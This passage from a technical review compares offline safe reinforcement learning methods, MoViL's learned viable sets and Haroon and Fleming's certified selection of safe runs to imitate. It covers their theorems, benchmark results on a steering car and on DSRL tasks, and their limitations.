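The network outputs 0.96 for a share of 0.1 and 0.67 for a share of 0.01. A calibration step then converts the output back into a share before comparing it with $p_{\min}$. The choice of $\tau$ therefore affects which examples the network fits best, but in principle not which states it keeps. The drawback of the threshold is that a safe action taken by only 1% of the robots is too rare for a state to be kept.

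However, if a robot went on for at least $k$ steps without a violation after a recorded state, that state stays in layer $k$ whatever the network predicts. The recording proves that $k$ safe steps are possible if transitions are deterministic, but if they are random, the robot may only have been lucky, so the braking example applies here too.

Wang and Zhang protect these states because wrongly removing a state does more damage in later layers than wrongly keeping one. Suppose a robot can only move one way round a loop of harmless states. If the network wrongly removes one state, the state before it no longer has a safe step and is removed in the next layer. The removals continue round the loop until none are left. Each later layer checks a wrongly kept state again.

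That argument concerns training. After training, wrongly keeping a state is the more dangerous error because the agent may enter it, while wrongly removing one mostly makes the agent more cautious.

### When the layers are right

Wang and Zhang prove that the procedure can recover safe regions that the data support. Let $C$ be a set of states in which at least a share $\alpha$ of the recorded behaviour makes a safe step that stays in $C$. Let $\varepsilon_+$ be the most by which the network overestimates the share of safe steps, and $\varepsilon_-$ the most by which it underestimates it. If transitions are deterministic and

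$$\varepsilon_+<p_{\min}\le\alpha-\varepsilon_-,$$

then every learned layer $\hat K_k$ satisfies $C\subseteq\hat K_k\subseteq K_k$. The procedure keeps all of $C$ and never keeps a state from which $k$ safe steps are impossible.

With $p_{\min}=0.1$ and $\alpha=0.3$, for example, the network may overestimate a share by less than 0.1 and underestimate it by up to 0.2. But these limits have to hold in every state of the previous layer, including states with little or no data nearby, so nobody can check them from the recordings. The theorem also doesn't guarantee finding every viable state, since a state where 5% of the behaviour is safe may fall outside any suitable $C$.

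### The test on a steering car

Wang and Zhang checked the learned sets on a simulated car that moves at constant speed and steers around a circular obstacle. This problem has only three state variables, so it can be solved accurately on a grid. MoViL and FISOR learned from the same 200,000 recorded steps, while a third method, FVI, used the car's equations. The results are averages over three training runs.

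| Method | Unsafe states rated safe | Safe states rated unsafe | Training time |
|---|---|---|---|
| MoViL | 0.42% | 0.62% | 46 s |
| FISOR | 0.00% | 5.52% | 84 s |
| FVI | 0.21% | 0.91% | 2,985 s |

MoViL's results came close to those of the method that was given the equations, and it took a fraction of the time. FISOR made no dangerous errors but ruled out more safe states. Wang and Zhang point out that, because of the discount, its zero threshold doesn't mark the exact edge of the viable set. But the discount can't be the whole reason FISOR ruled out more safe states, since discounting the worst-moment value makes danger look smaller. The expectile is a likelier cause, because the recorded steering was random and any $\tau$ below 1 leaves some weight on the turns that hit the obstacle.

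The data suited MoViL unusually well, because only a full turn avoids the obstacle at the edge of the viable set, and the recordings were deliberately made to include many full turns. The horizon was also short. Accuracy levelled off at about ten layers, or one second of driving, so the experiment doesn't show how errors build up over a hundred layers.

### Seventeen tasks

The larger test used 17 DSRL tasks with a cost limit of 10. Each cell gives the average reward score, then the average cost score, where a cost score of 1 corresponds to that limit.

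| Method | Bullet-Safety-Gym | MetaDrive | Tasks within the limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| MoViL | 0.56, 0.04 | 0.58, 0.03 | 17 |
| GSCO | 0.52, 0.07 | 0.42, 0.15 | 17 |
| FISOR | 0.43, 0.17 | 0.40, 0.38 | 16 |
| CPQ | 0.33, 3.10 | −0.06, 0.12 | 13 |
| LSPC | 0.50, 0.88 | 0.71, 1.09 | 9 |
| Constrained decision transformer | 0.73, 1.41 | 0.44, 1.18 | 6 |

GSCO and LSPC both use generative models of recorded actions to keep the policy near the data. Only MoViL and GSCO stayed within the cost limit on every task, and MoViL earned more reward. MoViL's highest cost score on any task was 0.11.

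With costs that low, MoViL left most of the budget unused. LSPC met the limit on five of the nine driving tasks, and on four of those it earned more reward than MoViL, for example 0.97 against 0.79 on a medium road with sparse traffic. MoViL is the better choice there for a user who wants no violations, but a user who can tolerate a cost of 10 would get more reward from LSPC.

### MoViL's fallback

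MoViL first trains a policy to imitate the best safe runs, which are the 20% with the highest return among runs with a cost of at most 10. At each step, this policy proposes its average action. Two networks then estimate how likely this action is to lead to a violation or leave the learned safe set. If either estimate is above 1%, the program compares the proposed action with nine random variations of it and takes the one with the lowest predicted cost.

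The average of several recorded actions may not appear in the data. If half the robots passed an obstacle on the left and half on the right, the average action steers straight toward it. The check can catch this only if its networks give a sensible output for an action missing from the data. Their training labels all came from recorded actions, and the recovery theorem doesn't guarantee a sensible output because it covers the sets of states, not the networks.

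The fallback is riskier because picking the lowest of ten predicted costs can repeat the mistake of the 20° turn in the aisle, and the chosen candidate doesn't have to pass the safety check. MoViL limits this risk by scaling the variations to the spread of the imitated actions, so most candidates stay near the data.

An ablation on the eight Bullet-Safety-Gym tasks suggests that the fallback works best when used sparingly. Imitation without a check earned the most reward, but its cost came close to the limit. Always taking the candidate with the lowest predicted cost earned much less reward and had a higher cost than the full method.

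This may also explain why cost went up and reward went down in the ablation that removed the protection of observed safe segments, even though the procedure should then remove more states and become more cautious. If the check wrongly rejects many good proposals, the fallback has to act more often, and it is the less safe of the two. Raising $p_{\min}$ from 0.2 to 0.3 on a drone task also raised cost and lowered reward. Knowing how often the fallback acted in each case would confirm or refute this explanation, but Wang and Zhang don't report it.

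### Choosing whole runs to imitate

Haroon and Fleming (2026), in *Certified Safety Curation*, remove safety scores from deployment altogether. They use a safety estimate only to choose which recorded runs a policy should imitate. Their method also needs less information than a cost for every step:

1. A judge compares pairs of 30-step clips and says which is safer. From 1,000 such pairs, a network learns a danger score $D(s)$ for each state. The model takes the probability that clip A is safer than clip B to be $1/(1+e^{-x})$, where $x$ is B's total score minus A's.
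2. The program scores every recorded run by the average of $D$ over its states.
3. The judge looks at 200 randomly drawn runs and says whether each went over the cost limit. These answers determine how many of the lowest-scoring runs the program may keep.
4. A policy imitates the runs that remain.

(In the experiments, the benchmark's own cost function played the judge.)

The third step provides a statistical guarantee. The program first tests the 15% of runs that look safest. Suppose this group includes 28 of the 200 judged runs, and three of those 28 went over the limit. If a quarter of the whole group were unsafe, we would expect about seven unsafe runs among the 28, and would see three or fewer only about 5.5% of the time. That is below the permitted error rate of 10%, so the program certifies that at most a quarter of the group is unsafe. It then tests larger groups until one fails.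 If the first group fails, the program certifies nothing and makes a cautious selection without a certificate.

The probability of certifying a selection with too many unsafe runs is at most 10%. This guarantee is *distribution-free*, meaning it holds regardless of how the runs arose or how good the danger scores are, as long as the judged runs are drawn at random and judged correctly.

The probability that a given certificate is wrong can be much higher than this. On the Ant task, less than 1% of repeated draws led to a certificate, and every one of those certificates was wrong. Haroon and Fleming therefore recommend reporting the estimated chance of certification alongside the result.

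### A safe training set and an unsafe policy

The certificate applies only to the selected data, so a policy that imitates those data can still be unsafe. On Swimmer, a simulated swimming robot, 14.5% of the selected runs were unsafe, well under the permitted 25%, but the policy's average cost was 58.9 against a limit of 20. Even when every run was correctly labeled and policies imitated only runs within the limit, they exceeded it on 3 of 20 tasks.

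The policies stayed within the limit on 12 of the 15 main tasks, as many as imitation with a label for every run. The program could certify only four selections, so most of these safe policies had no certificate. To bound the expected cost of the policies themselves, Haroon and Fleming ran each one for 2,000 episodes per training run. The bound fell below the limit on 10 of the 15 tasks, but this method required running the policies, which offline learning is supposed to avoid.

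The certified selections also helped another method, the constrained decision transformer. It exceeded the limit on both certified navigation tasks when trained on all the data, but stayed within the limit in all 36 runs across four tasks when retrained on certified selections.

Haroon and Fleming argue that a program should select whole runs because avoiding a hazard takes a sequence of actions, and giving more weight to individual safe-looking steps breaks up these sequences. When they weighted single steps by the exact cost, HalfCheetah's policy reached a cost of 235 against a limit of 20. FISOR also weights single actions, but they didn't include it in their comparison, and their result doesn't refute it. Their weights made unsafe steps rarer but never excluded them, while FISOR gives no weight to an action with a predicted violation wherever a safe action exists.

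At deployment, the imitating policy acts without a critic. This avoids the risk of a critic favouring an unrecorded action by mistake, but it also leaves nothing to stop the policy from taking one. If the policy reaches a state that the selected runs never visited, it takes whatever action its network predicts there.

### Scoring states or actions

Haroon and Fleming also tested a danger score that depends on the action as well as the state, $D(s,a)$, trained on the same comparisons. On four of five tasks, the two scores led to about equally safe policies. On Hopper, a one-legged robot task with few safe runs in its data, the average cost was 29.1 when the score included the action and 18 when it used only the state, against a limit of 20.

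They call this difference suggestive. The action-based figure is an average of three training runs, with costs of 35.8, 37.2 and 14.2, while the other is an average of five. Hopper's results also depend heavily on how many runs the program keeps. With the state-only score, its average cost was 33 in one version of the main experiment and 3 in another that kept fewer runs. This difference of 30 is much larger than the difference between the two kinds of score.

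Haroon and Fleming suggest that a score that includes actions depends too closely on what the behaviour policy happened to do. That may be right, but the test did not cover unrecorded actions, because both scores rated only recorded runs.
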